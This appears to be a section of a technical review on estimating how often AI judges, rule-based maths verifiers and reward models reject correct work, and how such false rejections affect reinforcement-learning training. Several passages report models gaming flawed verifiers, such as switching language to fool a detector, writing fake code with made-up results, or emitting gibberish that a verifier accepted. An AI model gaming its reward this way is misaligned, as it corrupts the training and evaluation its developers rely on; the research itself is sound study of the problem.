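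If a team knows from another source what share of an unlabelled set is good, it can use that set to estimate how often the judge accepts bad answers. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes corrections of this kind. Suppose 40% of the unlabelled answers are good, and the judge rejects 52% of the whole set. If its false rejection rate is 10%, rejected good answers make up 4% of the set and rejected bad answers make up the other 48%. Since 60% of the set is bad, the judge rejects 80% of bad answers, which is its specificity. Unusually easy known-good cases would bias this estimate too. If they led the team to measure a false rejection rate of 5% instead of 10%, the estimated specificity would be 83%.

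Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, use a weaker condition. A good case's chance of entering the set may vary, but only with attributes that somebody has recorded. A hospital's testing protocol, for example, may make some patients more likely than others to receive a diagnosis. The chance for a good case with attributes x is its propensity score, e(x), and the remedy is to give each case in the set a weight of 1/e(x):

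weighted rate = total weight of the rejected cases ÷ total weight of all cases in the set

Suppose the website has 10,000 correct answers on file, and the staff sample one in ten of the typed answers but only one in a hundred of the photographed ones.

| | Correct answers on file | In the set | Rejected | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 6,000 | 600 | 30 | 10 |
| Photographed | 4,000 | 40 | 8 | 100 |

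The raw rate is 38 ÷ 640, or 5.9%. The weighted rate is (30 × 10 + 8 × 100) ÷ (600 × 10 + 40 × 100) = 1,100 ÷ 10,000, or 11%, which is correct. The staff would get the same answer by measuring the two kinds separately and averaging the rates according to their true shares. Because the weighted rate depends so heavily on 40 photographs, its margin of error is about five points either way, compared with 2.4 points for 640 answers drawn at random.

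*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated this effect with 10,000 cases and a model whose sensitivity was 75%, which means its false rejection rate was 25%. When the test data favoured cases far from the model's cutoff, which are easy to classify, the apparent false rejection rate fell to 15%. When the data favoured cases near the cutoff, it rose to 37%. Weighting brought both estimates back to 25%, with somewhat wider intervals. Changing the balance of positive and negative cases had no effect, since the rate depends only on the positive cases. The simulation used the exact selection probabilities, which a real team would usually have to estimate.

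Weighting works only if every kind of good case has some chance of entering the set. If the staff collect no photographs, they have nothing to weight, and the range is 3% to 43% again. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proves similar results about the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. If selection could have worked in any way, the data generally leave a range of possible trade-offs. If selection depended only on recorded attributes, and every kind of case had a chance of being selected, the data give a single answer.

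Selection bias is hardest to correct when it depends on a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose the staff who chose the photographed answers picked only those with neat handwriting. Among all correct photographed answers, half are messy, and the program rejects 20% of the neat ones and 50% of the messy ones, or 35% overall. The true false-rejection rate is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% = 17%, but the weighted rate is still 11%. Weighting by typed or photographed can't correct this, because the set contains no messy photographs and the files don't record whether the handwriting is neat.

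Bekker and Davis explain why the data alone cannot reveal biased selection. If one kind of case rarely appears in the known-good set, either few cases of that kind are good or the good ones are seldom selected, and both explanations fit the data equally well. Their method therefore needs further assumptions, such as that the attributes influencing selection are known. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* also describes biased selection as particularly challenging, and says that existing methods for handling it need either estimates of the propensity scores or overly restrictive assumptions. A team testing a judge will usually do better to have experts label a small random sample of the target population than to use any of these methods.

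### Easy cases and spectrum bias

Known-good sets often contain too many easy cases. For instance, a teacher who tests an AI essay marker on a textbook's model essays will find that it accepts nearly all of them. The pupils' good essays have odd structures and unusual arguments, and the marker may reject many more of those.

In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem for medical tests in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. One of their examples was a blood test for colon cancer that measures a protein called carcinoembryonic antigen. The test had looked promising in patients with advanced cancer, but it missed many more early-stage cases. Doctors now call this spectrum bias. A test's sensitivity is an average over patients with mild and severe disease, so it changes with the mix of patients.

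Medical software can likewise perform worse than expected when hospitals use it on new patients. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that buyers often can't rely on a vendor's figures, because developers usually build such systems for a different population or setting. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that alerts hospitals to sepsis, a life-threatening condition. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A different mix of patients is only one possible explanation.

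An AI judge's false rejection rate can depend heavily on the difficulty of the problems. In an experiment from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. The researchers had 15 language models answer 4,444 problems in maths, college subjects and logical reasoning, 64 times each. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across the models and sorted the problems into four equal groups. GPT-4o judged the answers without seeing the official solutions, and the researchers measured false rejections on 5,000 correct answers sampled from each group.

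Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are checking. If the verifier's answer is wrong, a correct one looks wrong to it. Another language model reviewed GPT-4o's reasoning and found such an error in solving the problem in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems. A judge that relied entirely on this strategy and always got a particular problem wrong would reject every correct answer to that problem.

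Some of the 49% may be justified rejections, because Zhou and colleagues counted any response with the right final answer as correct, even a lucky guess with bad reasoning. Such guesses probably make up a larger share of correct answers on hard multiple-choice problems than on easy ones. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would reject far fewer correct answers to these problems. But a current judge is likely to show the same pattern on problems that are hard for it. In the same study, two models that reason at length before giving a verdict also recognised correct answers less often as problems became harder.

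Changing only the mix of easy and hard answers can therefore produce almost any false-rejection rate between 0.6% and 49%. If a set contains only answers from the hardest and easiest quarters, and a share h comes from the hardest, the measured rate is 0.6% + 48.4% × h.

| Share of the set from the hardest quarter | Measured false rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 12.7% |
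| 50% | 24.8% |
| 100% | 49.0% |

The mix also changes when the model under evaluation improves. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of the hardest and easiest problems, and a weak model solves 10% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones. Only about a tenth of its correct answers are to hard problems, so the judge rejects 5.2% of its correct answers. A stronger model that solves half of the hard problems and the same share of the easy ones would have 17.3% of its correct answers rejected. The judge is the same, but its false rejection rate has more than tripled. A team that measured the rate on the weak model's answers would underestimate how many points the judge was costing the stronger one. (Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognised stronger models' correct answers slightly more often on the same problems, which would offset a little of this.)

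False rejections can also concentrate in particular tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write checkers, which are programs that check the work of AI agents. In one batch of 222 checkers, between 68 and 75, depending on the test conditions, rejected every case, good or bad. These checkers caused 93% to 96% of the false rejections. If about a third of tasks have such a checker, a random sample of ten tasks will usually include between one and six of those tasks, so the measured false rejection rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 60%. A team that wants a reliable average should sample many tasks and report how many have a checker that rejects everything.

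### Cases that an earlier judge has filtered

Suppose a company once used a keyword filter that blocked every draft reply containing the word "refund". It now tests a new AI judge on the replies it sent in those years, and the judge rejects 2% of them. But replies about refunds make up 15% of the acceptable drafts that the judge will see, and it rejects 60% of those. Its actual false rejection rate is 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 60% = 10.7%. The test misses the problem because the old filter kept replies containing "refund" out of the archive.

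The same filtering occurs in many fields. Benchmark builders do it when they keep only tasks whose reference solutions pass the tasks' tests (see *Audits that start from the rejected cases*). Lenders try to correct for it with methods called reject inference (see *Credit: repaid loans and randomly approved applicants*). Psychologists who study hiring call one of its effects range restriction (see *Hiring: successful employees and rejected applicants*).

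The problem of selective labels in lending and bail comes from the same kind of filtering. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an extreme example. Put in terms of loans, everyone in the population would repay, but the current model lends to only a tenth of them. A known-good set of borrowers who repaid would show a false rejection rate of 0%, when the true rate is 90%. This is the upper bound for s = 10% and f = 0%, so the worst case can happen. A model retrained on those borrowers alone would be as far as possible from one trained on complete data.

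Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Courts often assign bail cases to human judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. The method starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because outcomes exist for nearly all the kinds of people a stricter judge would see. An algorithm then detains the riskiest of this group until it releases as few people as a stricter judge does, and the researchers compare how many of the people released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge reoffend. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency to study bail decisions in New York City.

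Lenient decision-makers also provide better known-good sets. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 loan applicants to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 570 repay. The lenient one approves 920, of whom 850 repay. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but even if all 400 of the strict officer's would have, the 570 who did repay are 570 ÷ 970, or 59%, of that officer's good applicants. That is the minimum share. For the lenient officer, the minimum is 850 ÷ 930, or 91%. If a new credit model rejects 5% of the strict officer's good borrowers, its actual false rejection rate is between 2.9% and 44%. If it rejects 8% of the lenient officer's, the range is much narrower, from 7.3% to 16%.

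Filtering can also happen after the judge gives its verdict, if people check some verdicts more often than others. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this problem, now called verification bias, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy when a screening test is positive, so the patients known to have the disease are mostly those who tested positive.

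Suppose 1,000 patients take a screening test, and 200 test positive. Doctors biopsy 180 of these and find 90 with the disease. They biopsy only 80 of the 800 who tested negative, and find eight with the disease. The test caught 90 of the 98 patients known to have the disease, an apparent sensitivity of 92%. But if the same rates hold among the patients who weren't biopsied, about 100 of the 200 positives and 80 of the 800 negatives have the disease. The test then caught about 100 of 180 patients, a sensitivity of about 56%.

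Begg and Greenes's correction amounts to weighting by 1/e(x), with the test result as a recorded attribute. It assumes that patients with the same result and the same recorded characteristics were equally likely to be ill whether or not they had a biopsy. A team that audits an AI judge faces the same problem if it mostly rechecks accepted work. Most of the good cases it finds will be ones the judge accepted, so the false rejection rate will look too low. The team can apply the same correction if it chose randomly among the accepted cases and among the rejected cases, and knows what fraction of each it rechecked.

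Filtering can also make a judge look worse. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of common laboratory tests, so that doctors could skip tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the easiest cases never enter the data because those tests aren't run. In simulations, the models' apparent ability to rank abnormal results above normal ones fell up to 20% below its true value. A hospital might wrongly retire a useful model as a result.

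The researchers propose withholding a random share of the alerts. If the system withholds 5% of them, each test whose alert was withheld counts 20 times, and the weighted estimate recovers the model's true performance. This works even if doctors ignore some alerts for reasons that nobody records, because the hospital sets the probability of withholding an alert. A company could likewise send a random 5% of the drafts its judge rejects to a human reviewer and count each good one 20 times.

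### Judges tuned on the set or trained on its contents

A known-good set also loses its value if people use it to build the judge. Suppose a company writes 20 versions of its judge's instructions, tests them all on the same 200 good drafts and keeps the one with the fewest rejections. Even if every version had a true false rejection rate of 9%, and their errors were unrelated, the best would reject only about 11 drafts, or 5.5%. False rejections would seem to have fallen by more than a third, but the drop would be due to chance. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the company still needs fresh drafts to measure the chosen version's rate.

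A language model may have learned the known-good cases during training. Suppose a judge marks maths proofs, and its training data included a textbook's solutions. It might accept every proof from the textbook because it has memorised them, yet reject 15% of the correct proofs that pupils write on their own. A known-good set made from the textbook would show a false rejection rate of 0%.

This kind of memorisation occurs with popular benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers gave models the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for only 3.8%. The test concerned models that solve problems, but a judge built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have memorised the same problems. Cases written after the judge's training data ended, or never published, avoid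 this.

### Standards and work that change

A known-good case can also stop being good when the standard changes. Suppose a company used to let its staff promise delivery dates to customers but now forbids it. Of 200 replies approved under the old rule, 20 contain such a promise. The company's AI judge correctly rejects those 20 and wrongly rejects nine of the other 180. The measured false rejection rate is 29 ÷ 200, or 14.5%, but the true rate under the new rule is 9 ÷ 180, or 5%. The old cases therefore make the judge look stricter than it is. If the company had relaxed its rules instead, the old set would contain no examples of the newly acceptable replies and might make the judge look more lenient than it is. Old sets need to be rechecked against the current standard, and they need new cases when that standard widens.

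The work being judged also changes, especially when the judge's verdicts are used to train the model that produces it. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from a fixed set of outputs, while a model in training keeps producing new kinds of answer. They recommend measuring the rates of false acceptance and false rejection on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

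A judge's two error rates may not change equally when it evaluates a different model. Zhou and colleagues compared verifiers on answers from weak and strong models to the same problems. The share of correct answers that the verifiers recognised was mostly above 70% and rose modestly with the strength of the model that wrote them, but the share of wrong answers they caught fell sharply. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, because stronger models' mistakes tend to appear in consistent, well-structured arguments. If the problems stay the same, a known-good set may therefore remain useful for a new model even when the known-bad set does not.

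## Controlled tests on answers that are correct by construction or by expert marking

Many of the biases above arise because people take whatever good cases they can find. Researchers can avoid some of these biases by making the good cases themselves, or by sampling real work and having experts mark it. Most such tests use maths answers, because people rarely disagree about whether those are correct.

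### Rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning

In the rewriting test mentioned in the first section, Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* changes an answer, for example by adding a space or turning 1/2 into 2/4, and the verifier has to decide whether the new answer matches the original. A program can generate as many cases as needed, and nobody has to mark them.

Xin used 4,990 answers. About 3,000 came from public collections of maths problems, and Xin invented the other 2,000 because some forms of answer, such as sets and intervals, hardly ever occur in those collections. With 43 transformations and four verifiers, the test produced 307,420 verdicts. (Some of the transformations do change the meaning, so that the test also catches false acceptances.)

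Two of the four verifiers were the same free program, Math-Verify, with different settings. Both accept the first of these answers and reject the second:

- `\frac{1}{2}`
- `\frac{1}{2}.`

Each is one half, written in the typesetting language LaTeX. The only difference is the full stop.

Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle, and acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The paper describes this as a spread "on identical inputs", but the number of rewrites counted differs between verifiers. The last column below uses the paper's counts to give acceptance rates for all four on the same 31,266 rewrites.

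| Verifier | Rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Three-stage checker | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string normaliser, which tidies both answers and compares them character by character, no longer leads. It rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. Xin's scoring is fair to the programmers, who never claimed to support those forms. But a model in training loses its reward when a correct answer is rejected, whether or not the form was documented as supported, so a team choosing a verifier should check which forms its own answers will take.

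Rewrites that changed spaces, line breaks or punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the false rejections by Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. They made up half of the test, and the verifier rejected 37.2% of them, compared with only about 2.8% of the other rewrites. If they had made up a tenth of the test, the overall false rejection rate would have been about 6% instead of 20%. The rates for each kind of rewrite are therefore more informative than the overall rate, which depends heavily on the mix.

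Xin also separates rejections from failures to return a verdict. The three-stage checker tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. It returned a verdict on 87.3% of the rewrites and accepted all of those, but couldn't read the other 12.7%. Its false rejection rate is 0% if missing verdicts don't count and 12.7% if they do. The checker needs a fix to how it reads answers, not how it compares them. The distinction also affects false acceptance rates, since a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would have a rate of 0% if crashes counted as rejections.

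The three-stage checker had a different fault that only the known-bad cases exposed. It allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct number was 10,000 or more.

### What the rewrites leave out

A list of transformations contains only the variations its author thought of. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests similar verifiers on answers written by language models, and gives two examples of correct answers that a verifier rejected. In one, the official answer was a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model had written it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In the other, the official answer was π/4 and the model wrote 45°. The second pair is equivalent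 only because the question asked for an angle, so a verifier that never sees the question can't be sure of it.

The rewrites also don't occur as often as they would in a language model's answers. Xin applied each transformation wherever it fit, but a model may put a line break after one answer in a thousand and add a unit to one in five. Many systems also strip spaces before passing the answer to the verifier.

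A rewriting test can overstate how often a checker rejects correct answers, because the rewrites can contain more awkward punctuation than real answers do. The rates Xin reports may therefore not be a lower bound for real outputs, although Xin describes them as one. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected 5% to 12% of correct model answers on four sets of maths problems, compared with 20% and 46% of Xin's rewrites under the two settings. This comparison is rough because the versions of the program may differ. Xin supports the lower-bound claim with a published figure of about 38%, but that figure is a share of rejected answers, not a false rejection rate (see *Audits that start from the rejected cases*).

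Rewriting correct answers is best for finding faults. It can show that a verifier mishandles a full stop, which the programmer can then fix. To find out how often the fault changes a verdict, a team needs real answers.

### Real answers to maths and science questions

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets and collected 8,000 answers from four language models. GPT-4o labelled each answer by whether it matched the official one. To check these labels, two people separately marked 1,000 answers, including some to science questions. Their agreement with GPT-4o was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

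The researchers then ran three rule-based verifiers on the answers written by the strongest of the four models. They report recall, which is another name for sensitivity. On maths it averaged 0.86 to 0.93, and on general science it fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. As false rejection rates, the results are:

| Verifier | Average of four maths sets | Hardest maths set for the verifiers | General science |
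|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 14% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 8% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 7% | 12% | 53% |

The science questions covered subjects such as physics and finance, where answers are longer and less uniform. These verifiers are meant for maths, so the science figures show how they perform outside their intended use.

Some of the apparent false rejections in maths may be due to GPT-4o's mistakes. These verifiers accept almost no wrong answers, so nearly every wrong answer that GPT-4o included in the known-good set would be counted as a false rejection. By the earlier formula for contaminated sets, each 1% of wrong answers in the set adds nearly one percentage point to the measured false-rejection rate. That could explain a noticeable part of a 7% rate, but hardly any of a 53% rate.

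The verifiers also did worse on answers from stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on answers from the two models that reason at length, well below its recall on the two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers are hard to compare. This is the case-mix effect described in the previous section, where GPT-4o's false rejections were also concentrated on the hardest problems.

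### Language models as verifiers

Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model often doesn't reduce false rejections, even though a model can recognise that 45° equals π/4. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 from Cai, Wang and colleagues, whose language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones.

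False rejection rates vary widely between models. On the four maths sets, Huang and colleagues found a rate of about 3% for a small model trained specifically to compare answers. A general reasoning model of the same size averaged 24%, and the researchers noticed that small models can overthink simple cases. All of these models are small by current standards, and the check of a language-model grader described in the first section found no false rejections. A false rejection rate therefore applies only to a particular model with particular instructions, not to language-model verifiers in general.

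A hybrid verifier combines the two methods by applying the rules first and sending only the answers they reject to the language model. With Math-Verify applied first, the general reasoning model's false rejection rate fell from 24% to about 4%. Because the hybrid accepts an answer if either part does, it can never reject more good answers, or accept fewer bad ones, than either part alone would.

### Reward models

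The reward model in the first section that rejected 39.2% of correct solutions was AceMath-7B-RM, which Nvidia built to score maths solutions. To test it, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and altered the numbers in half of the solutions. This left about 747 correct and 747 incorrect solutions, so the 95% interval for the false rejection rate is about 36% to 43%.

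AceMath-7B-RM produces a continuous score, which the researchers converted to a yes or no with a threshold. At that threshold, the model accepted only 2% of the altered solutions, so a lower threshold might have been worthwhile.

The known-good cases were also the collection's own solutions, not answers from the models that the researchers went on to train. The reward model may reject those solutions more often than a language model's correct answers because of their style, or it may reject them less often. The researchers used the 39.2% rate to correct the rewards of two other language models, which assumes that the same rate applies to those models' answers.

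They tested a third reward model on programming problems, making the faulty programs by adding bugs to correct code. The model rejected 23.3% of the correct programs and accepted 53% of the faulty ones.

### Proof graders

Proofs are harder to test because there is no final answer to compare. An automatic grader often works from a reference proof and a marking scheme that gives points for particular steps, and a correct proof by another route may not contain those steps. Suppose a scheme gives two of its seven points for an intermediate result, and a student finds a correct proof that doesn't need it. A grader that applies the scheme literally gives the student five points, which is a false rejection if the pass mark is six.

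Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that their automatic grader for Olympiad proofs was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. This observation does not give the rate of such errors. Measuring it would take a known-good set of unusual proofs, marked by mathematicians who were free to depart from the marking scheme. Testing the grader on the reference proofs would not reveal this weakness, because those proofs are part of its input.

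A formal proof checker such as Lean checks every logical step and accepts any valid proof of the statement it is given, however unusual the route. However, that statement may not express the original problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found many faults in five Lean benchmarks, including statements that are impossible to prove. A solver who could prove the original theorem would still fail such a task.

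### How false rejections affect training

Most of these verifiers are built to train models, so the practical question is how much their false rejections harm training. Most of the experiments use a method called GRPO, in which a model answers the same question several times, often eight, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the model more likely to give answers with a positive result and less likely to give those with a negative result.

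If all eight answers are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects one, the average reward is 7/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The rejected answer then gets a normalized reward of −2.6 and each of the others gets +0.4, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer. If only one of the eight is correct and the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards are 0, and the model learns nothing from a rare success on a hard question.

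If false rejections are random, pushes of the first kind cancel out over many groups, because every correct answer is equally likely to suffer one. What remains is a weaker signal. If a model gets a question right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share μ of its answers, El Mansouri and colleagues show that the average update is multiplied by

J × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(μ(1 − μ))

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, as before. With 10% false rejections and no false acceptances, J is 0.9 and μ is 0.9p. The multiplier is then 0.94 for a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, and 0.69 for one that it gets right 90% of the time. Easy questions suffer more because they produce more correct answers for the verifier to reject.

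Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse random errors mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model learns more slowly as J falls, stops learning when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. If a verifier has no false acceptances, J reaches 0 only when it rejects every correct answer, so on this theory random false rejections alone can slow learning but never reverse it.

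Experiments broadly agree. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times for each setting, with random errors added to the rewards:

| Errors added | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 48.4 |
| 5% false rejections | 48.2 |
| 10% false rejections | 47.8 |
| 5% false acceptances | 47.6 |
| 10% false acceptances | 46.8 |

At a rate of 10%, false acceptances lowered performance by 1.6 points and false rejections by 0.6. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added random false rejections at a rate of 50%. Their two models learned more slowly but ended close to where they would have with a perfect verifier, although Gupta and Joshi point out that one model finished somewhat lower.

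Longer training may not always make up the difference. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small models with both kinds of error, and the gap in accuracy persisted even when the models produced many more answers per question. This may be partly because developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under such a penalty, a model trained on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy however long the training lasts. Developers also have limited budgets, and when training stops at a fixed time, a model that learns more slowly ends up worse.

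The same verifier can do more damage when it selects answers than when it is used in training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that flipping 10% of the verdicts at random had no measurable effect on training. When the verifier instead picked the best of several answers, flipping verdicts at the same rate removed 43% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have brought, because a single wrong verdict can spoil the choice of an answer, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts.

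### When the errors follow a pattern

Real false rejections are seldom random. Math-Verify rejects the full stop every time, and a model in training can learn to leave it out.

Egashira and colleagues studied faulty verifiers using sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a computer can mark these perfectly. They then added faults to the perfect verifier. One faulty version rejected correct answers that contained a common LaTeX symbol. The models first stopped using the symbol, then improved normally and reached nearly the same accuracy as with the perfect verifier.

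A more extreme version rejected every answer in English. Its false rejection rate started close to 100% but soon fell, and accuracy rose later. The Qwen model had switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model had started repeating certain English words, which fooled the language detector.

In this experiment the false rejection rate fell because the model learned to avoid everything the verifier wrongly rejects. The verifier itself had not improved. A team that measured only the trained model's answers would see a low rate and might think the verifier was fine, but on English answers from any other source the rate would still be near 100%. This is another reason to measure at the start of training as well as the end, as Gupta and Joshi recommend.

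If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, such as geometry, the model gets no reward for those questions and can't learn from them. False acceptances are more dangerous, because a model can learn to trigger them. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", one model began to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

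### Repairing real false rejections

Injected errors may not resemble natural ones, so it helps to see what happens when researchers remove an ordinary verifier's errors. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a rule-based program called Prime Verifier, which wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers produced during training. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the questions. When two larger language models were used to check the answers, that figure was 35%. By that check, the model being trained had solved the other 15% of questions at least once but received no reward.

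The researchers trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier rejected. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. Its average score on four benchmarks was 51.82 without TinyV and 54.46 with it.

| Benchmark | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
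| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check with rules. Without it, the average rises by only 0.2 points. They had also chosen training questions on which false rejections occurred, so training on a typical set would probably have produced a smaller gain. But they marked the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier itself. If the TinyV-trained model more often gave correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier rejects, those scores understate its improvement. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 2.8 points on average. Most of that again came from HardVerify-Math, but the model also gained almost five points on AMC.

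Choosing questions with simple answers isn't a good way to avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions that rules can mark easily, and it averaged only 49.18.

Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from their hybrid verifier. Replacing Math-Verify with it raised the average on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by about a quarter. They then trained the verifier's language model to recognise more correct answers, which it did on a fixed test set. But after about 450 training steps, the model being trained with the new verifier began to output a single "{" or a page of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The best score before the collapse was 55.6, barely higher than with Math-Verify's rules alone. A known-good set couldn't have revealed this problem, because the verifier's false rejection rate had improved.

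### Correcting the rewards instead of the verifier

If a team can't repair its verifier, it can try to allow for the errors in the training program. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. Write f for the false rejection rate and a for the false acceptance rate. Their "backward" correction replaces each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

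(r − a) ÷ (1 − a − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to one verdict at a time, so it needs both error rates and works badly when J is small.

The "forward" correction needs only f. In its simplest form, every accepted answer gets a weight of f and every rejected answer gets a weight of −(1 − f). Suppose f is 20% and a is 5%. The verifier accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so its average weight is

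0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

It accepts a wrong answer 5% of the time, so that answer's average weight is

0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75

On average, training leaves correct answers alone and pushes wrong ones down, which makes the correct ones more likely. The false acceptance rate a affects only the strength of the push. At a = 15%, the push would be −0.65, still downward. This is why a known-good set, which measures the false rejection rate f but not a, is enough.

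Cai and colleagues estimate f during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi put the share rechecked at about 10%. Suppose the rules accept 600 of 1,000 answers and reject 400, and the language model finds that 10 of 40 rechecked rejections were correct. Then about 100 of the 400 were correct, and f is roughly 100 ÷ (600 + 100), or 14%. The calculation assumes that every accepted answer is correct, which is reasonable for rule-based maths verifiers but would be wrong for most language models used as judges.

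Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment where false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues used a version of the backward correction with error rates they had measured, and gained up to 6.7 points with AceMath-7B-RM.

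Egashira and colleagues are less impressed with the correction by Cai and colleagues, which they describe as effectively a change in learning rate, the setting that controls how large each update is. There is a good argument for this. When errors are random and J is positive, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average and is merely too small, so a larger learning rate would also make it bigger.

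Both corrections also assume the same f for every correct answer, which is a harder problem. Suppose f averages 20% because the verifier rejects 40% of correct answers written as decimals and none written as fractions, and the two forms are equally common. With the forward weights, a correct decimal gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2, and a correct fraction gets +0.2. The model still learns to prefer fractions, because the gap of 0.4 is the same as without the correction, when the average rewards were 0.6 and 1.

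Errors in the answer key cause similar problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes. The forward correction failed in that study even though the researchers gave it the true error rates.

Estimating f separately for each form of answer would remove the gap between decimals and fractions, but this would require a known-good set with enough cases of every form. Where the cause is as simple as the verifier rejecting a full stop, fixing the verifier is easier.

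## Resubmitting accepted work to a blind reviewer

Unlike a maths problem, a research paper or a change to a large piece of software has no official answer that a program can check it against. The best evidence that such work is good is often that qualified people once accepted it. Researchers can therefore resubmit accepted work, hide the first decision from the new reviewer, and count the rejections.

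In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published an experiment in which they resubmitted recent psychology articles to the journals that had published them, under invented author names and institutions. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions, according to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026). Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

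This result is hard to interpret. With only nine articles, the Wilson interval for the rejection rate runs from 57% to 98%. Some of the eight rejected articles may also have failed because their authors now seemed to be unknown. At the WSDM conference in 2017, reviewers who could see a paper's authors favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions.

### METR's test of code reviewers

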